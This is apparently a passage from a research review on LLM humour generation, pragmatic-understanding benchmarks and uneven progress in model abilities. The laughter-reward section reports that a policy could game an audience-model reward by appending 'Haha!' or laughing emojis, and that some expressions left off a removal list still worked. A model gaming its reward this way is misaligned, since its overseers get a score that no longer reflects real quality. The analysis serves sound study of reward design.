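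Training on the reward seems to have shifted the model towards the judge's taste and away from that of the people who read the results. However, nobody collected human ratings before and after training, so the experiment cannot show whether the jokes became less funny or were never funny.

The judge's scores also depended on the prompt, but better prompting improved them only in some cases. Claude 3.7 gave the cat joke 6 out of 10 when a reader asked how funny it was. It gave 3 out of 10, with sensible criticism, when the reader warned that some of the jokes would be bad and asked for honesty. Another reader tried to reproduce this and got 7. The blogger could not find a prompt that reliably made OpenAI's models score the jokes below 7 or 8, even by telling them that non-sequiturs aren't funny.

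### Laughter as a reward

Larson's own work aimed at good humour in ordinary conversation. Two models share an office task, such as sorting a supply closet, and one sometimes teases, jokes or complains. The other, the policy, is instructed to reply naturally, with no mention of being funny.

Larson tested two ways to reward humour and looked for tricks that could defeat them. The first was an automatic test for replies that are surprising but still make sense. A model predicted an ordinary reply and then one with a twist. To pass, the actual reply had to differ enough in meaning from the ordinary prediction and be closer to the one with the twist. A second model measured meaning by turning each text into a list of numbers.

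Of 50 witty replies, 12 passed. When Larson shuffled the words of 50 replies, 13 passed. A further check for fluent language distinguished all the real replies from the shuffled ones. But a later version that combined the two checks also rejected some witty replies and failed other tests, so Larson did not use it for training.

#### Appending "Haha!"

The second reward came from an *audience model*, a language model that continues the conversation as another participant. After each of the policy's replies, it predicts the probability that the next response will begin with laughter. Larson calls the resulting score *taste*. With L for the natural logarithm of that probability, the score for a reply is

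(L + 18.4)/18.4, or zero if this is negative.

The score is 1 when laughter is certain and roughly 0 when its probability is one in 100 million. In the first training run, L averaged about −14.3, which corresponds to a probability of less than one in a million. Differences in the score therefore mostly reflected differences between tiny probabilities of laughter.

Adding "Haha!" to the policy's reply raised L by 6.36 nats on average, making laughter about 580 times as likely. That can raise the taste score by up to about 0.35. A laughing emoji added 5.75 nats. A listener would naturally join in with someone else's laughter, so the prediction may have been reasonable, but it gave the policy an easy way to raise its score without being wittier.

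Laughter by the other speaker also raised the policy's score, by about 0.10 on the following turn. Removing laughter only from the policy's replies would not have prevented this, so Larson removed it from both speakers' words in the copy given to the audience model. This almost eliminated the advantage of "Haha!", "lol" and the other expressions on the removal list, but three emojis and "xD", which were not on the list, still added 4.4 to 5.6 nats.

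These tests show only what a policy could exploit. In the conversations of Larson's policy, the four unlisted expressions remained rare, and overall use of laughter rose only from 5.4% to 6.0%. *jokegen2 1t rl*, which describes another joke-writing project, reports that its reward included a rule against signalling laughter, because the model would otherwise learn to append something like "lmao" to everything.

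#### What the training improved

Larson trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters in three successive runs. To evaluate each run, Larson used a composite score:

grounding × (1 − repetition) × (1 + 0.5 × taste) × format.

Grounding is the share of replies that stay on topic, and repetition measures how much the policy repeats itself. Format is 1 if no reply contains Chinese characters or text between asterisks, and 0 otherwise. The training reward used similar components but added them together. In the second and third runs, taste had three times the weight of either grounding or repetition. The table shows changes relative to the model before any of this training. For the second and third runs, Larson had set a goal of raising taste by at least 0.015.

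| Run | Change in composite score | Change in taste |
|---|---|---|
| First | +0.0593 | Almost none |
| Second | +0.0257 | +0.0032 |
| Third | +0.0903 | +0.0092 |
| Third, retested | +0.0951 | +0.0148 |
| Third, retested again | +0.1092 | +0.0086 |

The third run's composite score rose from 0.652 to 0.742. Under the scoring formula, the 0.0092 gain in taste accounts for only about 0.003 of that rise. About two-thirds of the rise came from a drop in sessions scoring zero, from 184 in 1,000 to 110, since sessions above zero averaged about 0.8. The policy got better at meeting the format and topic requirements, which are easy to check, but hardly improved on taste, the component meant to measure humour.

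The gain in taste was probably real, since it was positive in all three tests of the third run, but it was very small. A gain of 0.0092 makes laughter about 18% more likely on average, whereas adding "Haha!" made laughter hundreds of times more likely before Larson closed that loophole.

Larson also tried to find out whether having too few trainable weights had limited the earlier runs. Each run trained only a small set of added weights, and the third run used four times as many as before. The taste score still fell short of the goal. The starting model, training conversations and scoring method also changed, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the additional weights.

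No people rated the conversations before and after training, so it is unknown whether even the small rise in taste would have amused anyone. Larson compared the audience model with a scorer trained on New Yorker caption ratings. The caption scorer had learned to rank new captions, but it tended to disagree with the audience model about replies in conversation. One author preferred the audience model's choices in a limited review. This is some support for using the audience model in place of the caption scorer, but not for using it to measure human amusement.

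### Training on selected jokes

Developers can also improve the examples that a model learns from. In *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on jokes written by larger models. The larger models wrote 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts, using six personas, including a cynic, a neurotic and a lover of wordplay. An LLM judge, Llama 3.3-70B, ranked the jokes for each prompt, and the researchers used the top ten for training.

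They tested it against 14 other models on 400 new prompts, again with Llama 3.3-70B as the judge. The fine-tuned model came third with a rating of 1128, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, at 1059. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 69-point lead means the judge would prefer the fine-tuned model's joke to Gemini's about 60% of the time.

Further training on preferences did not help. Direct preference optimisation on pairs of one joke from the top five and one from the bottom five produced a rating of 1124, practically the same as before. A second method, which weighted every joke by its rank, did worse.

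Ajayi and Mitra conclude that careful data selection matters more for humour than the alignment method or model size. Their result supports a narrower conclusion, because fine-tuning had already used the judge's ranking to choose its examples, which left little new information for preference optimisation to add. The preference pairs also came from the larger models rather than the small model, which might have learned more about its mistakes from comparisons of its own jokes.

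The choice of judge may also have skewed the results. Llama 3.3-70B both selected the training jokes and judged the trained model's output, so any bias toward a certain kind of joke would have shaped the training data and then raised the model's score. A second judge, Qwen 2.5-72B, ranked the 15 models in nearly the same order, which makes it less likely that a bias unique to Llama explains the ranking. However, the second judge belongs to the same model family as the student and one of its teachers, and both judges may share biases that people do not have. The researchers also planned to have people evaluate 60 pairs of jokes, but that is too few to confirm the order of 15 models.

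### Jokes in front of people

The largest recent test with human audiences was SemEval's *MWAHAHA* (2025), a competition whose name stands for "Models Write Automatic Humor And Humans Annotate". Systems had to write jokes that included two rarely combined words or related to a news headline, which made it harder to reuse old jokes. In another part of the competition, systems wrote captions for animated images. Volunteers from the public and paid annotators chose the funnier of two entries (MWAHAHA results page).

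Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026) report in *SemEval-2026 Task 1* that 37 teams submitted systems. The teams' methods included reinforcement learning, fine-tuning, humour theories, personas, and generating many jokes before ranking them. The organisers' entry used simple prompts with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a relatively cheap model, and tied for first in every part. Most of the elaborate systems that scored higher were only slightly ahead, with overlapping margins of error.

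Tikhonov and Ivanov submitted the winning entry in English and Chinese. They had three large models write 50 candidates for each prompt and used a preference model based on Humor Arena to choose among them. They argue that models can now produce plenty of jokes and that it is harder to pick the ones an audience will like. Their result is consistent with this, but because the entry tied with a simple baseline, the competition provides little evidence that their selection method helped. The preference model also had to predict the taste of an audience whose votes it had not seen.

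The competition compared systems with each other, so it can't show how close any of them came to human comedians. In *AI Humor Generation*, Kim and Chilton (2025) compared their system with people. The system wrote Instagram image captions for an audience in their teens and twenties. It looked for unusual details in an image and connected them to familiar troubles such as student loans or a bad group project. A model fine-tuned on humorous Instagram comments then wrote 30 captions, and a second model, tuned to the same audience's taste, chose the best five.

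In a survey covering 20 images, people rated these captions significantly funnier than those from GPT-4o with ordinary prompting, and only 0.08 points below the most upvoted human comments on a five-point scale. Kim and Chilton describe their system as equally funny to the human comments because the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). A result so close to the threshold is not evidence that the two are equal, but it suggests that the difference is small, since a standard 95% interval would run from about zero to 0.16 points. The most upvoted comments are also a demanding comparison because other users had already picked them out.

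## Understanding what speakers imply

Getting a joke is one case of *pragmatic understanding*, the more general skill of grasping what a speaker means beyond the literal words. In an example from *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022), Esther asks Juan, "Can you come to my party on Friday?", and he answers, "I have to work." Esther will understand that Juan isn't coming, although he hasn't said so. A meaning that a speaker conveys without stating is called an *implicature*.

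In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners can work out implicatures because they expect speakers to cooperate. A cooperative speaker is truthful, relevant and clear, and says as much as needed but no more. Grice called these rules *maxims*. Esther can therefore reason that if Juan could come, he would probably have said yes and would have had little reason to mention work.

The inference is probabilistic. Suppose that people who can come to a party mention work in 2% of their replies, and people who can't come mention it in 30%. If Esther initially thought there was a 50% chance that Juan could come, his mention of work makes it about 94% likely that he can't (0.30 divided by 0.32).

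Those percentages depend on the situation. If Juan tends bar at the place where Esther is holding the party, "I have to work" means he will be there. An answer key gives one meaning for each exchange and assumes nothing unusual is happening. It also records Juan's reply only as "no", leaving out that he gives a reason and softens his refusal. Hu, Floyd and colleagues note in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (2022) that their answers are "correct" only relative to a norm, and that people vary widely in how they use non-literal language.

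### Fine-tuning and size in early models

Ruis and colleagues tested models on 600 exchanges like Esther and Juan's. They completed each exchange with "which means no" and again with "which means yes", then checked which version the model gave a higher probability. They could not get probabilities from ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they had those two answer yes or no. Guessing would score 50%. People averaged 86.2%, and the best person scored 92%.

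| Model | Fine-tuning | No examples in the prompt | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 110 million parameters | None | 54.8% | 53.3% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | None | 57.7% | 68.7% |
| Cohere, 52 billion | None | 58.5% | 65.1% |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | One instruction per dataset | 60.8% | 61.7% |
| Cohere-command, 52 billion | One instruction per example | 60.2% | 75.4% |
| text-davinci-001, size unknown | One instruction per example | 72.3% | 74.5% |
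| GPT-4, size unknown | One instruction per example | 81.8% | 82.0% |

GPT-3 has about 1,600 times as many parameters as BERT but scored only three points higher without examples. The kind of fine-tuning mattered more than size. Models did best when developers had written a separate instruction for every training example, which gives more varied training data than one instruction per dataset.

Size still helped, and it helped most in the models with this kind of fine-tuning. OpenAI had not published the sizes or training methods of its models, so GPT-4's lead could have come from either. The two Cohere models are easier to compare because they are the same size. Fine-tuning made almost no difference when the prompt contained no examples, but it made a ten-point difference when the prompt contained five. This suggests that some of the ability was already there but had to be elicited. Prompting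 GPT-4 to reason step by step also brought it to the human average.

*PUB* (2024), a larger benchmark, found that fine-tuning on instructions helped small models but that its advantage shrank as models grew.

Hu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, later known as PragMega, whose wrong answers show what kind of mistake a model made. In one, Nate is about to leave the house when his wife points at a full bag of garbage and asks, "Are you going out?" The correct answer is that she wants him to take the garbage out. One wrong answer is the literal reading, that she wants to know his plans, and two others only share a word or an association with the story.

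The best models did well. Like people, they usually chose the literal answer when they were wrong. They were weakest on humour, irony and remarks that openly break one of Grice's maxims. For example, Jane is asked about the man she was with last night and replies, "The latte is unbelievable here."

One of the best models was a Flan-T5 with only 3 billion parameters, although the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 did little better than chance on yes-or-no implicatures. Test format evidently affects scores a good deal, so a low score on one test is weak evidence that a model can't understand what speakers imply.

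### The ability at each stage of training

Open models later allowed researchers to test the same model after each stage of training. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of replies with similar content but different effects. For example, a colleague who is asked on a Friday, "Are you going to the gym?", might say, "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up," or, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model had to explain what the speaker intended by each reply and why someone might prefer that wording. GPT-4.1 compared these explanations with references that GPT-4o had written and the researchers had checked.

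Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored about 6 out of 10 after pretraining alone. After preference optimisation, models generally scored 8 or more. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the later version of a model.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning beats pretraining alone | Preference optimisation beats supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 72.4% | 76.9% |
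| OLMo 2 32B | 43.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7% | 68.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.3% | 90.4% |

In both families, supervised fine-tuning helped the largest model least, which fits the pattern in *PUB*. Preference optimisation helped every model. But it also teaches models to write clear, well-organised prose, which may explain some of the gain because the test requires a written explanation. Human raters largely agreed with GPT-4.1's preferences, but they read the same prose and could have been swayed by it too.

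Yu and colleagues also repeated the yes-or-no test, in which writing style plays no part. After pretraining alone, OLMo 2 7B scored 71.7% and the 32-billion-parameter version scored 75.5%, compared with 57.7% for the much larger GPT-3. Pretraining by itself has now produced a good part of pragmatic understanding, though Ruis and colleagues reasonably concluded that it had not yet done so in the models they had.

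The amount of pretraining data seems to matter, as well as model size. Qwen3 1.7B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, scored 6.48 on the explanation task, while the larger OLMo 2 7B, trained on 4 trillion, scored 6.13. The two datasets also differ in content, so this comparison doesn't isolate quantity. The cleanest comparison of model size is between two Llama 3.1 models pretrained on the same data, and the 70-billion-parameter model won 66% of the time.

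### Where models match people and where they stay literal

By late 2025 the best models were close to the human average on many of these tests. Brglez and Vintar (2025), in *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice*, adapted two benchmarks into Slovene, which took more than translation. In one English question, a mother says of her son's new girlfriend, "This young lady is 100% polyester", meaning she seems unnatural. The translators replaced this with a Slovene idiom about playing blind mice.

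On 100 questions about metaphor, irony and jokes, GPT-5 scored 99%. On 240 questions about Grice's maxims, it scored 81–82% and people scored about 85%. GPT-5 and people both scored 67–68% on remarks that break the maxim of manner by being vague or roundabout. The widest gap was on remarks that give too much or too little information, where people scored 81–84% and GPT-5 scored 66–69%. A second version of GPT-5, tuned for chat, scored 70–76%.

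The open models scored lower, and their ranking did not follow their size. Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, did about as well overall as Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. All these scores may be somewhat inflated because the models could have seen the original questions in training.

#### Giving and guessing clues

*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) used a party game to test models as both speakers and listeners. The speaker sees a secret number on a scale between two opposites, such as hot (0) and cold (100), and gives a clue to help listeners guess it. For 70, one person gave the clue "early winter", and listeners guessed 76 on average.

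As listeners, the largest models were nearly as accurate as people, and their average guesses correlated strongly with people's. But their guesses varied much less. People who hear "early winter" disagree about how cold it is, while a model tends to put most of its probability on a few numbers.

Models did worse as speakers. To improve their clues, the researchers had them do what Grice's account requires and consider how a listener would take each alternative. The model proposed 32 clues and chose among them with probabilities proportional to

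P(speaker gives the clue) × P(listener guesses the number from the clue),

where a language model also played the listener. The table shows how far listeners' guesses were from the secret number, so lower is better.

| Who gave the clue | Error with Qwen3 32B as listener | Error with people as listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, answering directly | 14.4 | 15.5 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning first | 12.3 | 14.2 |
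| Qwen3 32B, reasoning and weighing alternatives | 6.8 | 11.6 |
| People | 9.9 | 9.0 |

Weighing alternatives helped human listeners, but only about half as much as it helped the model listener. Qwen's best clues beat people's clues when the model was the judge but lost when people were. The human clues probably had an advantage, because the study collected several for each number and kept the one that people understood best. Even so, a developer who used only the model listener as a reward would have concluded that Qwen was already the better speaker.

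#### Lawns and pizza

Models stayed more literal on sentences with "if". *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models with 313 people in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. One question asked whether Paul got the money after Mary had said, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€", and the lawn had not been mowed. Another asked whether there was pizza when John wasn't hungry and Mary said, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven."

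Logic doesn't settle either question, because a conditional whose first half is false counts as true whether or not its second half is true. But people answered that Paul did not get the money more than 88% of the time, and that there is pizza 57% of the time.

Twelve of the models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, followed the logic in both cases. Eight others interpreted every "if" as "only if", so they gave the human answer about the lawn and the wrong answer about the pizza. Llama 3.3 70B, the most accurate model on average, used a rule that often agreed with people but did not adjust it to the situation. It matched the key on 97% of questions like the lawn one and 17% of questions like the pizza one.

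The answer key is a poor standard for the pizza questions, since 43% of people's answers disagree with it. The wording may also have encouraged caution. Each question began "Based on what Mary says, is it true that", and a careful person could reasonably reply that what Mary says isn't enough to tell.

Morosi and colleagues found that training for reasoning made no difference to accuracy, but their averages include control questions that most models got right, which could hide a difference. By the paper's classification, ten of the 12 models that kept to the logic were reasoning models or hybrids, compared with three of the eight that read "if" as "only if". Training on problems with strict answers might encourage strict readings, but this is only a hypothesis because the numbers are small and several models come from the same company.

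### A model that writes and marks its own exercises

Pragmatic questions have no verifier, and human labels are expensive. *PRAGREST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses neither. The method gives a model a topic, such as planning healthy meals, and a description of one kind of pragmatic inference. The model writes a short scenario, a question about it and a reference answer. A copy of the same model, without further training, then judges the quality of each question, and the method keeps the half that this copy is most confident about. Qwen3-14B wrote 6,000 usable questions, and this filter kept 3,000.

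Next, the model answers its own questions using a script based on Grice's idea. The script contains instructions to consider what the speaker would probably have said if they had meant something else, and to compare that with the words they chose. The judge keeps the answers that agree with the reference. The model is fine-tuned on these answers without the script in the prompt, so that it learns to make the comparison without being prompted to. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards it for new answers that the judge accepts.

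Park and colleagues tested the resulting models on Hu's questions (PragMega) and on Ruis's yes-or-no exchanges (which they call Ludwig). The margins are standard errors, which indicate how much a score might vary with a different sample of questions.

| Model | PragMega | Ludwig |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before this training | 73.4% ± 3.3 | 80.3% ± 1.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, before this training | 81.7% ± 3.0 | 82.7% ± 1.5 |
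| Qwen3-14B, after this training | 85.8% ± 2.7 | 86.5% ± 1.4 |
| People | 86.4% | 86.2% |

#### Training compared with size

On PragMega, training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 7.1 points to 80.5% ± 3.0. Before training, the larger model scored 8.3 points higher than the smaller one, so training the smaller model made up for most of the difference in size. The larger model gained only 4.1 points from training, perhaps because it was already close to the human score. On Ludwig, however, training the larger model added 3.8 points, more than the 2.3 points gained from size.

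These differences are too uncertain to rank. Judging by the percentages, PragMega had 169 questions, so the three gains on it amount to 12, 14 and 7 more correct answers. If the models' errors were independent, each gain would have a standard error of 4 to 4.5 points. The real uncertainty is probably smaller because all the models answered the same questions, but it is still large. When Park and colleagues trained the larger model three times, its score on Ludwig averaged 85.1%, a gain of 2.4 points, which is nearly identical to the gain from size.

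It is much less likely that training had no effect. The larger model also rose from 71.8% to 80.3% on a third test, which covers expressions that stand for something else, such as "the White House" for the people who work there. Two models from other families, Gemma-4-E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, gained 5.3 and 6.7 points on average across the three tests.

#### What the model already knew

The researchers supplied the script, descriptions of pragmatic inference, some sample questions and the criteria for a good question. The models wrote and judged the answers themselves, without being told what the speakers in the exercises meant. A model with no idea what "I have to work" implies could not have taught itself this way, so much of the improvement probably came from ability the models already had. This is consistent with how well models now do after pretraining alone.

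Most of the gain did not require the comparison with alternatives. The larger model reached 84.6% on PragMega and 84.3% on Ludwig with a more general script that only instructed it to consider the context. The full method added two correct answers on PragMega and 13 on Ludwig.

Random rewards have improved Qwen's mathematics scores, so a gain in Qwen alone would be weak evidence that the judge's verdicts mattered. The gains in Gemma and GPT-OSS strengthen the evidence, but a run with random verdicts would be a better check. Another useful comparison would be to paste the script into the prompt of a model without this training. If that produced the same gain, training would have added little beyond convenience.

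Outside supervision does not always do better. *Understand the Implication* (2025) trains models to write out their reasoning about indirect answers before choosing a label. When Park and colleagues adapted this method to Qwen3-8B, using explanations written by GPT-4o-mini, the model's score on PragMega fell from 73.4% to 69.8%. Its score on Ludwig rose, but a version of Ludwig was in the training data.

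#### A judge that is right four times in five

Two of the researchers checked the judge on 100 answers and agreed with it on 80. The published rates imply that the judge accepted 50 answers, 11 of which (22%) they considered wrong, and rejected 50, nine of which they considered correct. Requiring more confidence from the judge did not help, because it was as confident about many of its mistakes as about its correct verdicts.

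Training can still work with such a judge. In this sample, it accepted 81% of the correct answers and 21% of the wrong ones, so correct answers would earn a much higher reward on average, as long as the judge's mistakes are scattered. If the judge consistently accepts one kind of misreading, the policy can learn to produce it more often, and a judge that began as the same model is likely to share the policy's misreadings. Scores on questions with human answer keys went up, so this problem did not prevent improvement here, but it might in a longer run.

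The researchers also judged each answer with the model's reference answer in front of them, so we can learn little from their 80% agreement about how often the reference itself was wrong.

On PragMega, overly literal readings fell from 30 to 15 and failures to see a speaker's intention fell from 40 to 22, as labelled by GPT-4.1-mini. Inferences that went beyond the evidence did not become rarer. This suggests that the models learned to look for hidden meanings more than they learned to recognize when the evidence doesn't support one.

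### From test questions to conversation

Most of these tests give the model a short story and ask what somebody in it meant, which warns the model that the literal meaning may not be enough. In conversation, the model gets no such warning and has to reply to the remark instead of explaining it. When Ruis and colleagues asked a GPT-3 model, "Have you seen my phone?", it replied, "Yes, I have seen your phone," but didn't say where it was, as a person would have.

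Test-takers also have only the context that the question gives them. In one English question from the Slovene study, Emily, who lives in the Middle East, is asked how she liked her holiday at a forest resort. She says, "It was so green." She could be delighted, or she could be avoiding saying that she was bored. A friend would know from her tone, or would ask. A multiple-choice test doesn't allow clarifying questions, although asking one may be the best response to an ambiguous remark.

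*Implicature in Interaction* (2025) came closer to ordinary use by giving models explicit guidance about implicature and asking people which responses they preferred. The paper states that the preference result applies only to a selected set of comparisons, and that the study does not show that models consistently infer implicatures on their own.

Unstated context can also matter for safety. *When Humans Leave Context Unsaid* (2026) argues that preference training has made models better at refusing openly harmful requests but is still limited when the danger is apparent only from what the user leaves unsaid.

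#### Do raters discourage brevity?

Preference training could make models worse at speaking pragmatically even as they get better at understanding what speakers imply. If someone asks "Have you seen my phone?", "It's in your bag" is all the answer they need. A rater might still prefer a longer reply that confirms having seen the phone, says where it is and offers more help. Reward models have tended to favour length, and a policy trained on such choices would learn to spell everything out.

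None of these studies tests this directly. Preference optimisation improved the explanations that Yu and colleagues collected, but their task required explicit, complete answers, which such training might encourage. The clue-giving game would be a better test because a clue can be only a few words long. Researchers could collect clues from one model after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning and after preference optimisation, and have people guess the numbers from them. If the last version gave better explanations but worse clues than the earlier ones, preference optimisation would be the likely cause.

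Even then, longer answers would not always be a fault. Juan can leave things out because Esther knows him. A model often has no information about the person it is talking to, so it may need more words to be reliably understood.

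## How unevenly abilities have progressed

Almost every new model comes with scores for mathematics and coding. Researchers seldom repeat the same test of humour, pragmatic understanding or writing on later models, so there is much less evidence for the common impression that these abilities lag.

### Mathematics and technical work

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of unpublished mathematics problems. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems that can take a specialist days to solve. A model submits its answer as a short program, and Epoch grades it automatically.

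| Model | Date | Tier 4 score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 2% | 48 private problems |
| GPT-5 Pro | 2025 | 13% | Same problems |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | 19% | Same problems, ten times the token budget |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 98% | Corrected set, 41 private problems |

The scores for Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, GPT-5 Pro's comes from Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4* newsletter, and Astra's comes from OpenAI's own announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch raised the token budget in November 2025 because models kept exceeding it. In June 2026 it released a corrected version of the benchmark, which addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven.

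The corrections can't explain the whole rise. Gemini 3 Pro solved nine of the 48 private problems, and three more attempts ended in technical errors. Even if it had solved those three and all 12 corrected problems, it would have scored 24 out of 41, or 59%, while Astra's score corresponds to 40 out of 41. The earlier rise from Grok 4 to Gemini 3 Pro is less certain, because eight of Grok 4's attempts hit technical errors. If all eight had succeeded, it would have matched Gemini's 19%, but that is unlikely because it solved only one of the other 40 problems.

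OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 private problems and their solutions. That access probably matters little here. Five of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved at least once were among the 20 that Epoch had held back, and a model that misses only one problem must have solved at least 19 of those 20.

Terminal-Bench-Science tests AI agents on 70 tasks from scientists' own research. With the same agent software, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 10.5% of the tasks and the later Claude Opus 5 completed 30.0%. Progress between the two models was fast, but the best model tested still failed most of the tasks, so abilities are very uneven even in work that can be checked automatically.

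The software around a model can affect its score as much as a new model generation does. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a model learns to solve unfamiliar interactive environments. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software ARC Prize uses to compare models and 99.9% with software that included context-management features designed by OpenAI. Anyone who compared the higher figure with an older model's standard score would credit the model with about 37 points that came from the software.

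### Humour and pragmatic understanding

Humour has no comparable series of results. HumorBench and the SemEval competition each tested one group of models at one time, and nobody appears to have given several generations of models the same humour test with human judges.

Scores on the yes-or-no exchanges that Ruis and colleagues collected give a rough picture of progress in pragmatic understanding. GPT-4 closed 85% of the gap between GPT-3's score and the human average, and the much smaller Qwen3-14B later did about as well as GPT-4 before any special training, although researchers did not question all the models in the same way. *Implicature in Interaction* found a similar pattern when it compared five models with human interpretations. GPT-3.5 did poorly on all three classes of implicature, GPT-4 came close to people on two, and GPT-4o came close on all three.

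Pragmatic ability doesn't appear to have stalled. Yet *Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview from October 2026, describes pragmatic scores as well below human performance overall. It cites a 2024 study for this and adds that memory and other tools are probably changing the situation. Some of the apparent lag may come from repeating old results.

### Open-ended writing

The best repeated measurement of open-ended output covers its variety but not its quality. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompts to 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. Some prompts asked for original uses of everyday objects, a standard creativity test called the Alternate Uses Task. 100 others came from Infinity-Chat, a collection of real requests to chatbots.

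The researchers turned each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the distance between different providers' responses to the same prompt. A distance of zero means that the two lists point in the same direction. Between the earliest and latest groups of models, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the Alternate Uses Task, and from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the real requests. To keep providers with many models from dominating the results, the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per provider in each period, and the distance fell every time.

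Patel and colleagues' data support the claim that different companies' models now give more similar answers on such tasks. This is narrower than their conclusion that models are becoming less creative, because answers can be similar or different regardless of how good they are. On the Alternate Uses Task, they also treated each model's whole list of uses as a single text, so lists could become more similar because of a shared format. They recommend checking response length and structure in later work.

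In *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) tested 14 models in February and March 2025 and found that creativity scores had not improved over the previous 18 to 24 months. In one test, the model lists ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible. GPT-4's average result in 2023 was better than about 83% of people's, while GPT-4o's was better than only 43%.

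But GPT-4o was one of the weaker models on this test. Llama 3.3, Claude 3.7 and Grok beta all averaged around the 82nd percentile, level with GPT-4's earlier result. The prompt also mattered, as Claude 3.5 fell from the 78th percentile to the 49th when the prompt no longer named the test. On the Alternate Uses Task, the average originality score was 3.67, compared with 3.22 for GPT-4 in 2023. The difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), and the older figure came from only five objects. The study is therefore weak evidence that progress had stopped. It is better evidence that outstanding answers were rare, since only three of 1,061 responses on that task reached the top tenth of human scores.

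*CreativityPrism* (2025) found the opposite trend. Over two years, newer models scored higher on a combination of quality, novelty and diversity. One of the three domains it tests is logical reasoning, so some of the rise may come from abilities that are easier to check.

Reporting quality and novelty separately could resolve part of the disagreement. In *LLM Review* (2026), an LLM judge rated larger models' writing higher, but scores on rule-based measures of novelty hardly changed with model size. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) used models' own probabilities to measure the predictability of professional stories and the models' continuations of them. The models' writing was more predictable, and the difference was larger in versions trained to follow instructions or reason than in base models.

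People have judged the quality of models' writing, but mostly in one-off studies. *Fabula* (2026) reports that writers have complained of clichés, a lack of subtext and predictable endings in models' stories, while new models seem increasingly skilled. It also describes an experiment in which judges with graduate-level training in writing found that models fine-tuned on particular authors' work wrote convincing short prose in those authors' styles. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. Repeating such a test with each generation of models could track progress, though a model that writes good excerpts may not write a good novel.

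### Why the rates are hard to compare

A gain of one percentage point means different things at different places on a scale. One alternative is to compare odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. The last column of the table below assumes that faulty answer keys mark correct answers wrong on about 8.6% of questions, which caps scores at 91.4%.

| | 50% to 90% | 80% to 90% | 80% to 90%, with a maximum of 91.4% |
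|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in points | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Odds before and after | 1, 9 | 4, 9 | 7, 63 |
| Growth in odds | 9 times | 2.25 times | 9 times |

With correct answer keys, the rise from 50% is a much larger improvement in odds than the rise from 80%. With the faulty keys, the two improvements are equal, because the model that started at 80% went from 87.5% to 98.4% on the questions it could get right. A guessing floor causes a similar problem, because a starting score of 50% on a test with two options may be due entirely to chance.

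Disagreement between raters further limits how high a model can score. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports that experts who applied the same tests to stories had an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If experts passed half the stories on a yes-or-no test, two experts with that kappa would agree about 70% of the time. A model that perfectly reproduced one expert's verdicts would then score only about 70% against another's.

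LLM judges don't solve this. The same survey describes a 2024 study in which three models' ratings had almost no correlation with the experts'. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) also describes LLM judges as unable to reliably tell good writing from bad, and instead uses seven benchmarks to score separate narrative properties. The paper's model beat GPT-5.5 on all seven, but readers might still prefer GPT-5.5's chapters.

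The choice of benchmarks also introduces bias. Most have been easy to verify, as Wei noted, and people usually replace a benchmark when models start to do well on it. When *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) introduced its coding benchmark, the best model, GPT-5, scored 23.3%. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page, top models were scoring above 70% on the older SWE-bench Verified. How advanced the same models seemed at coding therefore depended on the benchmark. Scores on a new benchmark also have room to rise steeply, while scores on a ten-year-old test of irony may not. The rise in SWE-bench Pro scores is itself hard to interpret, because OpenAI later judged about 30% of the benchmark's tasks broken.

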